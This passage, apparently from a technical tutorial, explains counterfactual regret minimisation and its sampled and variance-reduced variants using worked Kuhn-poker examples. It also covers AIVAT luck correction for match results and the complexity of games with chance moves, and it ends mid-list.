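A solver gets the same kind of tree whether its chance nodes stand for a deck of cards or for one player's beliefs about another. The sequence-form linear program solves such a tree exactly, but it has to fit in a computer's memory. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes, has just under 10¹⁸ states. For games of that size, programs usually play against themselves many times, improving a little each round. Most use some version of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007).

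After many rounds, a player's *regret* is how much more they would have won per round with the best single strategy, given what the opponent did in each round. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regrets are below ε and both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. So if a method drives both regrets to zero, the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

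Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a regret for each action at each information set rather than for each complete plan, because Player 2 has 67 million complete plans in Kuhn poker with a thirteen-card deck. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so making each of those small also makes the overall regret small.

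### One round of CFR

Both players start with some behaviour strategy, usually the uniform one. Each round then has four steps, given here for Player 1:

1. For each information set I and each action a, compute the *counterfactual value* v(I, a) = Σ P_c(h) × P₂(h) × u(h, a), summed over the histories h in I. Here u(h, a) is Player 1's expected payoff from h if Player 1 takes action a there and everyone then follows their current strategy.
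2. Average these values, using the current probabilities of the actions, to get v(I). The regret for not having played a is r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I).
3. Add r(I, a) to a running total R(I, a).
4. Choose the next strategy by *regret matching*, which plays each action in proportion to its total if the total is positive, and never plays the others. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

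The weight in step 1 is the reach probability of h without Player 1's own factor. Suppose Player 1 currently never checks a Queen, so play never reaches the point where Player 1 has to call or fold with it. Player 1 still needs to know what calling would be worth, because whether checking would have been better depends on it. CFR therefore computes the value as if Player 1 had tried to get there, which is why the value is called "counterfactual".

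### The first two rounds with a Queen

In an example from Kuhn poker, both players choose every action with probability 1/2. When Player 1 holds a Queen at the first decision, the information set contains the deals QJ and QK. Each deal has probability 1/6, and neither player has acted yet, so each deal's weight is 1/6.

| Player 2's card | If Player 1 bets | If Player 1 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
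| Jack | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 |
| King | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2 | 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × (−3/2) = −5/4 |
| Counterfactual value | 1/6 × (3/2 − 1/2) = 1/6 | 1/6 × (3/4 − 5/4) = −1/12 |

The last term in the checking column covers the case where Player 2 bets after the check. Player 1 then folds half the time and calls half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2 against a Jack and −3/2 against a King.

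The current strategy is worth 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/2 × (−1/12) = 1/24. The regret for betting is 1/6 − 1/24 = +1/8, and the regret for checking is −1/12 − 1/24 = −1/8. Only betting has a positive total regret, so in the second round Player 1 always bets with a Queen.

This is a step away from equilibrium, in which Player 1 always checks a Queen. Betting looked good only because a Player 2 who plays uniformly at random folds half of all Kings. The same calculation gives Player 2 a second-round strategy of betting after every check, folding a Jack to a bet, and calling with a Queen or a King. Against this strategy, betting a Queen wins 1 from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, which is worth 1/6 × (1 − 2) = −1/6. Player 1 now calls with the Queen after checking, so checking wins 2 from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, which is worth 1/6 × (2 − 2) = 0. The second-round regrets are 0 for betting and +1/6 for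 checking.

The totals are now 1/8 for betting and −1/8 + 1/6 = 1/24 for checking, so Player 1 bets a Queen with probability 3/4 in the third round.

Strategies can swing back and forth like this for a long time. The guarantee applies to the average strategy, which weights each round's probabilities by the player's own probability of reaching the information set in that round. After two rounds, Player 1's average strategy bets a Queen 3/4 of the time, the mean of 1/2 and 1. For the later decision of whether to call after checking, the average is still the 1/2 from the first round, because Player 1 never checked a Queen in the second round and that round therefore has zero weight. This weighting is equivalent to averaging realisation plans in the sequence form.

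### How fast it converges, and why chance has no regrets

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that after T rounds a player's regret is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker this is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, or about 34/√T. To guarantee a regret of 0.01 takes 11.5 million rounds. A later analysis replaces |I| with a smaller number that depends on how the information sets are arranged, which cuts the requirement for Player 1 to a third. Both are worst-case guarantees, and real runs converge much faster.

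Chance appears in the algorithm only as the factor P_c(h). Regret matching keeps a player's regret low whatever the other players do, and chance counts as one of them. Chance needs no regret totals, strategy updates or average strategy, so the program stores nothing for chance nodes beyond the rules of the game.

If the algorithm also tracked regrets for chance, it would distort any game whose chance outcomes are not equally likely. Chance's payoff is 0 everywhere, so all its regrets would be 0, and regret matching would give its moves equal probabilities. This would not affect the deal in Kuhn poker, where the six branches are already equally likely. But in the penalty kick, goals, saves and misses would each occur a third of the time, wherever the players aimed and dived.

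Chance still makes a round expensive, because a program that computes the values exactly has to follow every branch of every chance node.

### Sampling the deal

Zinkevich and colleagues avoided most of this work by drawing the cards at random. They first shrank limit hold'em by *abstraction*, which treats similar situations as the same. They sorted hands into ten groups by strength in each betting round, which left 1.65 trillion states and 57 million information sets. In each iteration of CFR, the program drew one sequence of groups for the two players, so it visited only 18,496 states.

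Running 2 billion rounds on four processors took less than 14 days. The resulting strategy had an *exploitability* of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the abstract game. Exploitability is a strategy's average loss against the best possible reply when the players alternate seats, and it is zero for an equilibrium. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. After 200 million rounds, the exploitability was already below 13 thousandths, although the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

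Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), turned this trick into a general method, *Monte Carlo CFR*. In each round the program picks some set of leaves at random and ignores the rest. Let q(z) be the probability that leaf z is in the set. Player 1's estimate for an information set is

Σ P_c(z) × P₂(z) × P₁(I→z) × u(z) / q(z),

summed over the leaves z in the sample that lie beyond I. P₁(I→z) is the probability of Player 1's own moves between I and z. Without the division by q(z), and with all the leaves included, this sum is exactly v(I).

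The estimate is right on average as long as every leaf has some chance of selection. Leaf z contributes its term divided by q(z), but only in a fraction q(z) of the rounds, so the two factors cancel and the leaf adds P_c(z) × P₂(z) × P₁(I→z) × u(z) on average.

If the program draws the chance moves with the game's own probabilities and follows every move available to the players, then q(z) = P_c(z), and chance's probability cancels out of every term. The program has to be able to draw a deal, but it never multiplies by the deal's probability.

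In Kuhn poker, if the sampled deal is QJ, the estimates for Player 1's Queen are 3/2 for betting and 3/4 for checking, taken directly from the table without multiplying by the deal's probability of 1/6. The mean of the two estimates is 9/8, so the regret for betting is 3/2 − 9/8 = +3/8. It is also +3/8 if the deal is QK. The other four deals give no update for the Queen. Player 1 holds the Queen in one deal in three, so the average regret over all deals is 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8, which equals the exact regret.

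If the program uses different odds, the ratio P_c(z)/q(z) stays in the formula. Suppose Bob thinks Alice is strong with probability 9/10, but the program draws strong and weak equally often so that it learns enough about weak Alice. It must then multiply the results for strong Alice by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those for weak Alice by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

### How much to sample

The same formula covers a whole family of algorithms, which differ in what they sample. For updates to Player 1's regrets:

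| Scheme | What the program samples | Weight left on each payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full CFR | nothing | P_c(z) × P₂(z) × P₁(I→z) |
| Chance sampling | chance moves | P₂(z) × P₁(I→z) |
| External sampling | chance moves and Player 2's moves | P₁(I→z) |
| Outcome sampling | every move, so one leaf per round | P₁(I→z) / (probability of sampling Player 1's moves) |

A program's estimates get noisier as it examines less of the game in each round. Suppose it samples the deal QJ, and Player 2 would call a bet and would bet after a check. External sampling still tries both of Player 1's actions. Betting wins 2 and checking is worth 1/2, for an average of 5/4, so the regret for betting is 2 − 5/4 = +3/4. Outcome sampling might play only the path (QJ, check, bet, call), which wins 2. Its estimate for checking is then 2 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 4, because Player 1 checks and calls with probability 1/2 each.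 Its estimate for betting is 0, because it didn't sample that action. The regrets come out as +2 for checking and −2 for betting, which have the wrong signs and are sixteen times the size of the true regrets over all deals. The estimates are correct only on average over many rounds.

In return, outcome sampling is extremely cheap. Lanctot and colleagues measured the time per round in four games of similar size:

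| Game | Histories | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn poker with 500 cards | 22 million | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | 98 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe (players see each move late) | 70 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster (a chase in the dark) | 92 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

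In Goofspiel, both sampling methods visited a few million nodes of the game tree to get as close to equilibrium as full CFR did with 2.5 billion. External sampling clearly beat full CFR in three of the games and beat it by less in latent tic-tac-toe, where outcome sampling did worse than full CFR. The tests used a faster version of full CFR that skipped any part of the tree the opponent would never enter. In latent tic-tac-toe, this cut a round of the algorithm from 142 million nodes to as few as 5 million.

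In theory, external sampling needs only a constant factor more rounds than full CFR, and each round visits only about the square root of the number of histories if both players make about equally many decisions. The constant depends on p, the accepted probability of failure. Lanctot and colleagues' bound grows with √(1/p), which Farina and colleagues later improved to √(log(1/p)). If p is one in a million, this reduces the factor from 1,000 to about 4.

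### Public chance sampling

All the randomness in Kuhn poker is private, but Texas hold'em also has public cards. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer later turns up five cards that both players share. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, always sampled the public cards and tried all four ways of treating the private ones:

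| | Sample the opponent's cards | Go through all the opponent's cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample one's own cards | chance sampling | self-public chance sampling |
| Go through all one's own cards | opponent-public chance sampling | public chance sampling |

An algorithm can update many information sets in one pass over the tree by going through all of a player's possible cards, because the opponent's moves can't depend on cards they haven't seen. Going through all the opponent's possible cards makes each update more accurate.

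Public chance sampling does both, yet takes about as much computation per round as either of the two mixed versions. When all five public cards are on the table, a player can hold any of 1,081 two-card hands, so comparing every hand with every other would take over a million steps at each showdown. But the payoff depends only on which hand ranks higher, so if the hands are sorted by strength, the program can go through the list once, keeping a running total of the opponent's reach probabilities for weaker hands. After a correction for hands that share a card, this gives the same answer in about as many steps as there are hands.

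Johanson and colleagues compared the methods by computing time, averaging over five runs. In two shortened forms of hold'em with 16 million and 94 million information sets, both mixed versions were slower than plain chance sampling, while public chance sampling was much faster. In abstract versions of the full game, plain chance sampling performed best with 3.6 million information sets, because many of the hands that public chance sampling updates together fall into the same group, wasting much of the work. As the abstraction grew to 119 million information sets, public chance sampling matched and then outperformed it.

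They also used each method to solve an abstraction with 880 million information sets, then played the resulting strategies in matches of 10 million hands against a program that had come third in a 2010 competition. The strategies from public chance sampling did better at every point in the computation.

The last test was Bluff, a dice game also known as Liar's Dice, in which the players bid on all the dice but see only their own. With two dice per player, the game has 352 million information sets. Bluff has no public chance events, so public chance sampling samples nothing and does exactly the same updates as full CFR. It is faster than full CFR only because it handles all the dice rolls in one pass over the bids. Two dice can show 21 different combinations, so ordinary CFR would go through the bids 21 × 21 = 441 times. Public chance sampling reached a given exploitability considerably sooner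 than chance sampling did.

### Reducing the noise

Another way to improve a noisy estimate is to subtract something that one can predict. If a quantity is hard to measure but moves together with another whose average is known, one can correct each measurement by how far the other quantity was from its average. Statisticians call the second quantity a *control variate*. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, applied the idea to the game tree. The program keeps a *baseline* b(a) for each move a at a node, which is its current guess of what the move is worth. After sampling one move with probability q and finding a value of u, it uses

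b(a) + (u − b(a))/q for the sampled move, and b(a) for the others.

Say Player 1 has bet a Queen against the uniform Player 2, and the program draws Player 2's card. A Jack is worth 3/2 to Player 1 and a King −1/2, so the true average is 0.5. Without baselines, one draw gives an estimate of either 1.5 or −0.5, which is off by 1 each time. Now suppose the baselines are 1.2 for the Jack and −0.6 for the King:

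- If the program draws the Jack, the values are 1.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.8 and −0.6, which average 0.6.
- If it draws the King, they are 1.2 and −0.6 + 0.1/0.5 = −0.4, which average 0.4.

The estimate is still right on average, but now it is off by only 0.1. With perfect baselines it would be exactly 0.5 every time. Bad baselines can make the estimate noisier, but they cannot bias it.

Schmid and colleagues used a running average of earlier estimates as the baseline and passed the corrected values up the tree, so that each node benefited from the corrections below it. In Leduc poker, the six-card test game, their best version took one million rounds to reach an exploitability that plain Monte Carlo CFR took hundreds of millions to reach. The improvement nearly disappeared when the baselines ignored the player's action or when the program passed uncorrected values up the tree.

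Less noise also made it possible to combine sampling with CFR+, a faster version of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. In the Queen example, CFR+ would erase the −1/8 for checking after the first round. After the second, the totals would be 1/8 for betting and 1/6 for checking, so Player 1 would check four times in seven instead of once in four under plain CFR. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve limit hold'em for two players. But with ordinary sampling, CFR+ eventually falls behind plain CFR, probably because the resets remove errors that push a total below zero but keep errors that raise it.

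*Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (Davis, Schmid and Bowling, 2019) presents a baseline that is provably optimal under certain sampling schemes and can remove all variance from the estimates, even though the program follows only sampled paths.

### Which methods lead in 2026

No single algorithm is best for every game. When a program can go through the whole tree, the leading methods, which Kim and Sandholm (2026) describe as the state of the art in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, are CFR+, discounted CFR, which shrinks old regrets each round, and predictive CFR+, which chooses each strategy using a guess about the next round's regrets. When the tree is too big, programs sample parts of it instead. The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, which beat top professionals in 2017 and 2019, computed their overall strategies with Monte Carlo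 CFR. During play, they used full traversals to refine their strategies for the smaller part of the game they were in.

Researchers are still improving the update rule. Predictive methods can be unstable, and the usual fixes have parameters that need tuning. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) presents a version with constant regret, meaning that total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are played. Average regret after T rounds therefore falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

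Much recent progress comes from hardware. Kim and Sandholm rewrite CFR as matrix operations and run it on a graphics processor, which makes it up to four orders of magnitude faster than OpenSpiel's implementations on an ordinary processor. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game into a fixed program for the graphics processor. These speedups depend heavily on the baseline. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a graphics-processor method that beats basic CFR code but is much slower than the best single-threaded program on an ordinary processor.

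A recent idea for sampled CFR changes only how the program draws chance moves. Independent draws are uneven. In Kuhn poker, the probability that six deals include each of the six possible deals once is only about 1 in 65. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give each chance node a random starting point between 0 and 1, then add 0.618… (the golden ratio minus 1) at every visit and keep only the fractional part. A starting point of 0.1 gives the sequence 0.10, 0.72, 0.34, 0.95, 0.57, 0.19. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into six equal parts, one per deal, turns this sequence into deals 1, 5, 3, 6, 4 and 2, so each comes up exactly once.

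In experiments with 200 pairs of runs, this reduced exploitability by 28% in Kuhn poker and 25% in Leduc poker for the same number of node visits. The gain was 4% in a small Goofspiel, and there was no measurable gain in Liar's Dice or in four late-stage positions from Libratus's games. The program visited a typical chance node in those positions only 3 to 10 times, too few for the even spacing to matter. Even the ordinary sampler reached an exploitability of 0.0034 in Kuhn poker after 800,000 node visits, equivalent to about 15,000 full passes over the tree, far fewer than the worst-case bound requires.

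Li and colleagues can prove the estimates unbiased only for strategies fixed in advance, because the draws at a node now depend on earlier draws, which have already influenced the strategy. Restarting the sequence on each traversal keeps the usual guarantee, but in their tests resetting it every round removed most of the benefit.

The same experiments show that the best update rule can change when a program samples. On Leduc poker, after 300,000 node visits, the exploitabilities were:

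| Update rule | Independent draws | Evenly spaced draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CFR | 0.395 | 0.319 |
| Linear CFR (round t counts t times) | 0.300 | 0.227 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.412 | 0.340 |

### Taking the luck out of match results

Chance also makes it hard to tell which of two players is better after the solving is done. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount, against the program Claudico. They won by what professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for "action-informed value assessment tool", introduced a way to get more information from each hand.

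It builds on an older method, MIVAT, which corrects only for chance. Take any function that guesses what each chance outcome is worth to a player. For every chance move in the hand, MIVAT adds

(average guess over all possible outcomes) − (guess for the actual outcome).

The correction lowers the result of a player who got good cards and raises the result of a player who got bad cards. Because the average uses the known chance probabilities, the correction has an expected value of zero, however poor the guesses are.

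In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium payoff for each deal can serve as an exact guess of that deal's value. When Player 1 never opens with a bet, a King against a Queen is worth 1 to Player 1, a King against a Jack is worth 4/3, and the average over all deals is −1/18. If Player 1 wins 1 with the King against the Queen, the corrected result is 1 + (−1/18 − 1) = −1/18, so the win doesn't count in Player 1's favour. If Player 2 bluffs with a Jack against the King and Player 1 calls, Player 1 wins 2, and the corrected result is 2 + (−1/18 − 4/3) = 11/18. Over all deals, the correction lowers the standard deviation of a hand from 1.18 to 0.47, so a match needs only about a sixth as many hands for the same precision.

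The remaining luck in this example comes from the players' own random choices, such as Player 2's bluff. AIVAT treats these choices like chance moves whenever the player's strategy is known. Player 2 bluffs with a Jack one time in three, and the position is worth 4/3 to Player 1 before the choice and 2 after a bluff. The correction is 4/3 − 2 = −2/3, which lowers the result from 11/18 to −1/18. If both strategies are known and the guesses are perfect, every hand gives −1/18.

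Usually only one player's strategy is known, since human opponents can't supply theirs. In that case, AIVAT also averages over the cards the known player could have held. Suppose Player 1's strategy is known, and Player 2 bets after a check and turns out to hold a King. Player 2 couldn't see Player 1's card and would have done the same against a Jack or a Queen. One hand therefore provides evidence about both cards, and AIVAT weights each by how likely Player 1 was to play that way with it.

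Burch and colleagues tested this on games between programs. In the best case, both players in Leduc poker used the equilibrium strategy that had supplied the guesses. MIVAT then lowered the standard deviation by 34%, and AIVAT lowered it by 99.8% when given one player's strategy. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the guesses were less accurate, and AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategies it was given.

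In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation in a million hands of self-play from 26.0 chips to 8.1, using rough value estimates from a small abstraction. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, about a tenth as many were needed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the technique worked even better for DeepStack, a poker program with more accurate value estimates. In one match against five professionals, the poker program Pluribus lost money overall, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than they had.

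AIVAT is unbiased only if its guesses don't depend on the cards and actions they correct. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed what can go wrong by fitting the guesses to the same 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match that they were evaluating. Guesses chosen to minimise the spread of the results made all fourteen participants appear to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Poker players consider 100 an immense win rate, and the players can't all win in a zero-sum game. With other guesses, Kim and Sandholm could make the same player appear to have won or to have lost. They therefore advise fixing the guesses before looking at the data. They also show that giving less weight to hands with uncertain guesses can cut the number of hands needed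 by up to 43%, at the risk of some bias.

A fixed set of guesses can't improve during a match, however. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) let the guesses for each hand use all the earlier hands but not the hand itself, which keeps the correction zero on average. They also replace the usual confidence interval with one that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, so a match can stop as soon as the result is clear.

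Correcting for luck is worthwhile with language-model poker players because each hand can cost between 7 and 30 cents to run. On 71,439 pairs of hands played by 15 such setups, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. To estimate a win rate to within one big blind, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones. That ratio is based on a confidence interval that is only approximately valid. With an interval that is exactly valid for any number of hands, the ratio was 1.37, because such an interval must allow for the largest possible result, which stays large even when the correction removes most of the luck from a typical hand.

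## Do chance moves make a game harder to solve?

Every chance node adds branches to a game tree, so a game with many chance moves usually takes longer to solve. But for the most common task, finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, a game with chance moves is no harder than a game of the same size without them. For some other tasks, a single chance node at the root can turn an easy problem into one that probably has no fast algorithm.

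### What "harder" means

Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and the class *NP* contains those for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time.

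One problem in NP is *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. Checking a proposed selection takes only a few additions, but a list of 50 numbers has about 10¹⁵ selections to try. Subset sum is also *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Almost nobody believes that such an algorithm exists.

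In this section the input is the game tree, with its payoffs and chance probabilities, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still take a very long time on a game like hold'em, whose tree is enormous.

Two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall are easy to solve with or without chance moves, because the sequence-form linear program is about as big as the game tree either way. If the game is not zero-sum, finding a Nash equilibrium is already hard without chance. Hansen and colleagues point out that it is PPAD-hard even with two players, perfect recall and no chance moves. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though computer scientists doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find one.

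### The best plan without randomising

Chance does matter if a player has to commit to a pure strategy. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, list several reasons why a player might have to. For instance, people find fixed plans easier to learn, and regulators may want to verify in advance what a safety-critical system will do. The natural goal is the plan with the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning its average payoff against an opponent who knows the plan and gives the best reply.

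For games with perfect recall and no chance moves, Hansen and colleagues find this plan by working backwards from the leaves:

1. The value of a leaf is Player 1's payoff there.
2. The value of a Player 2 node is the smallest value that any move leads to.
3. At each of Player 1's information sets, look at every move and find the smallest value it leads to from any node in the set. Player 1 chooses the move for which this number is largest, and the number becomes the value of the whole set.

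The value of the root is the best guaranteed payoff. The algorithm visits each branch once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

Step 2 lets Player 2 choose separately at every node, as if Player 2 could see everything. Hansen and colleagues' key lemma shows that this does not change what a pure strategy guarantees. Suppose Player 1 hides a coin in one hand and Player 2 guesses which. If Player 1's pure strategy is "left" and Player 2 knows it, Player 2 can find the coin without seeing it.

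The proof generalises this. If there are no chance moves and Player 1's plan is fixed, any reply by a Player 2 who sees everything leads along one path to one leaf. With perfect recall, that path visits each of Player 2's information sets at most once. A Player 2 who sees less can therefore plan the same moves at those information sets and reach the same leaf.

In a variant of the hidden-coin game, chance tosses the coin under a cup and Player 2 calls heads or tails. Player 1 makes no decisions, and loses 1 if the call is right or wins 1 if it is wrong.

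| | Player 2 can't see the coin | Player 2 can see the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding place chosen by Player 1, who plays a pure strategy | −1 | −1 |
| Coin toss | 0 | −1 |

If Player 2 knows Player 1's plan, Player 2 knows where the coin is hidden but not how the toss came out. The tree now has two paths, one for heads and one for tails, and both pass through Player 2's only information set. A Player 2 who could see everything would make a different call on each path, which no strategy in the real game can do. Even with an extra step that averages over chance moves, the algorithm would report −1 for this game, but the correct answer is 0.

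### A game that solves subset sum

Jean Blair, David Mutchler and Michael van Lent showed in 1996 that finding the best guaranteed payoff of a pure strategy is NP-hard in zero-sum games with perfect recall and chance moves, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is unlikely to exist. Li and colleagues give a short proof that turns any subset sum problem into a small game.

Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 10. Chance draws one of the numbers with equal probability and shows it to Player 1, who keeps it or drops it. Player 2 sees neither the number nor the decision, and chooses A or B. Player 1 then receives:

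| Number drawn | Keep, A | Drop, A | Keep, B | Drop, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

The payoff for keeping a number under A is three times that number, which cancels the 1/3 probability of drawing it. Player 1's average payoff under A is therefore the sum of the numbers the plan keeps, and under B it is 20 minus that sum. For example, a plan that keeps 3 and 6 averages 9 under A and 11 under B, so it guarantees an average of at least 9.

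A plan can guarantee 10 only if its numbers add up to exactly 10. No selection from this list adds up to 10, and the best guarantee is 9. If the target were 8 (and 16 replaced 20), Player 1 could guarantee 8 by keeping 3 and 5. So a program that computes the best guarantee also solves the subset sum problem. With 50 numbers, the tree has only 200 leaves, but Player 1 has 2⁵⁰ plans.

If Player 1 may randomise, Player 1 no longer has to search for a matching selection. Keeping each number with probability 5/7 gives an average total of 5/7 × 14 = 10, which guarantees 10.

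The construction relies on chance to add up the numbers, since an average includes every branch. If Player 2 drew the number instead, only the worst one for Player 1 would count. It also relies on hidden information. When both players see everything, as in backgammon, one can average at the chance nodes and work backwards as usual. Li and colleagues sort out which combinations are hard, including games where one side is a team whose members can't share what they know:

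| Information | No chance moves | Chance moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both players see everything | linear time | linear time |
| Both have perfect recall, but at least one doesn't see everything | linear time | NP-hard |
| Player 1 is a team, Player 2 has perfect recall | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Player 2 is a team | the same as if Player 2 saw everything | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is a larger class of problems than NP. In the bottom right case, even checking what a given plan guarantees is hard, because it requires finding the opposing team's best reply. The NP-hardness results hold even if every leaf is just a win or a loss.

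### Advice during the game

The second task that chance makes harder involves the private adviser of a correlated equilibrium. In a game with several moves, the timing of the advice matters. In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced, the adviser draws a complete plan for each player from a publicly known distribution but reveals it one move at a time. Players learn the recommendation for an information set only when they reach it. They can ignore it, but then they get no more advice. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring advice that everyone else follows.

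Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the difference with a student who wants to work for a professor. Chance makes the student good or bad with equal probability, and only the student knows which. The student applies on white or blue paper, and the professor, who sees only the colour, accepts or refuses. The payoffs, with the student's first, don't depend on the colour:

| | Accept | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
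| Good student | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Bad student | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

If the colour reveals nothing, accepting is worth 5 to the professor on average and refusing is worth 6, so the professor refuses everyone and gets 6, while the student gets 0. Advice on complete plans can't improve on this. If the student's plan is "white if good, blue if bad", a bad student who reads it learns which colour a good student would use and copies it. Both types will always use whichever colour has the better chance of acceptance, so the professor accepts both equally often. If that frequency is a, the professor's average payoff is 5a + 6(1 − a) = 6 − a. The professor can get 6 by refusing everyone, so a has to be 0.

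When advice comes one move at a time, the adviser can toss a coin to pick a winning colour. The adviser tells a good student this colour, but tosses again to choose the colour for a bad student. The adviser tells the professor to accept the winning colour and refuse the other. Out of two good and two bad students, the professor accepts both good ones and, on average, one bad one. The student's average payoff is (4 + 4 + 6 + 0)/4 = 3.5 and the professor's is (10 + 10 + 0 + 6)/4 = 6.5.

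Everyone has reason to follow the advice. Two out of three students with the winning colour are good, so accepting them is worth 20/3, which is more than 6. Students with the other colour are all bad. A bad student doesn't know which colour is winning, because the recommendation for a good student stays hidden.

### Why the best advice is hard to find

Most games have many extensive-form correlated equilibria. Von Stengel and Forges left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find one when there are chance moves, and later work showed that it can. An adviser would usually want the best equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. In two-player games with perfect recall, finding it takes polynomial time without chance moves but is NP-hard with them.

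The adviser's distribution covers pairs of complete plans, so it is far too large to write out. Von Stengel and Forges instead use a *correlation plan*, which works like a realisation plan for two players at once. For each pair of sequences that can matter together, it gives the probability that the adviser recommends both. These probabilities have to add up. For example, the probabilities of "Player 1 checks, Player 2 bets" and "Player 1 checks, Player 2 checks" must sum to the probability of "Player 1 checks". Without chance moves, any table of non-negative numbers that adds up in this way comes from some distribution over plans, so a linear program of modest size finds the best equilibrium.

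Chance breaks this through parallel information sets, which a player reaches after making the same moves of their own. A game without chance always starts at the same decision, so the player who moves first has only one first information set. The opponent may have several parallel sets, depending on what they see. If chance moves first and each player learns something different about the result, both players can have parallel sets.

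A small game shows what goes wrong. Chance tosses two coins, and each player sees one of them and says yes or no without hearing the other. Both players win 1 if their answers match, except that after two heads they win 1 if the answers differ. Here is a table of recommendations that would win every time:

| Coins | Recommended answers |
| --- | --- |
| Two heads | (yes, no) or (no, yes), each with probability 1/2 |
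| Anything else | (yes, yes) or (no, no), each with probability 1/2 |

All the sums are right, because each player says yes half the time whatever the other player's coin shows. The table therefore satisfies the linear program's constraints and gives a payoff of 1. But no adviser can carry it out, because the adviser has to fix each player's answers to heads and to tails without knowing how the coins will land. If the players' answers match in the three cases other than two heads, all four answers must be the same, and the players lose after two heads. Every pair of plans loses in at least one of the four cases, so the true maximum is 3/4.

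The NP-hardness proof uses a larger game of this kind, which Li and colleagues describe. The game starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Chance picks a clause and shows it to Player 1, who points to one of its three parts. Player 2 learns only which variable Player 1 pointed to, and says "true" or "false". Both players win if the answer makes that part true.

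Player 2 doesn't know which clause came up, so the answer for x must be the same for every clause. The players can therefore win every time only if one assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard. Player 1 has a parallel information set for each clause, and Player 2 has one for each variable.

### Public chance moves are harmless

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2020) show that the difficulty comes from what players learn about chance, and that many games with chance moves are still easy to solve. Two information sets of different players are *connected* if some play of the game passes through both. The linear program is correct unless Player 1 has parallel sets I₁ and I₂, and Player 2 has parallel sets J₁ and J₂, such that I₁ is connected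 to both J₁ and J₂ and I₂ is connected to J₂. A program can check in polynomial time whether a game contains this pattern.

The pattern never occurs if both players see every chance move. If both players in the coin game saw both coins, each player's information set for "two heads" would be connected only to the other player's set for "two heads". The adviser could then choose a separate pair of answers for each case, and the players would win every time.

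Farina and Sandholm compare three versions of a game in which chance tosses a coin, Player 1 sees it and moves left or right, and then Player 2 moves:

- If Player 2 sees nothing, Player 2 has only one information set, and the linear program works even though the chance move isn't public.
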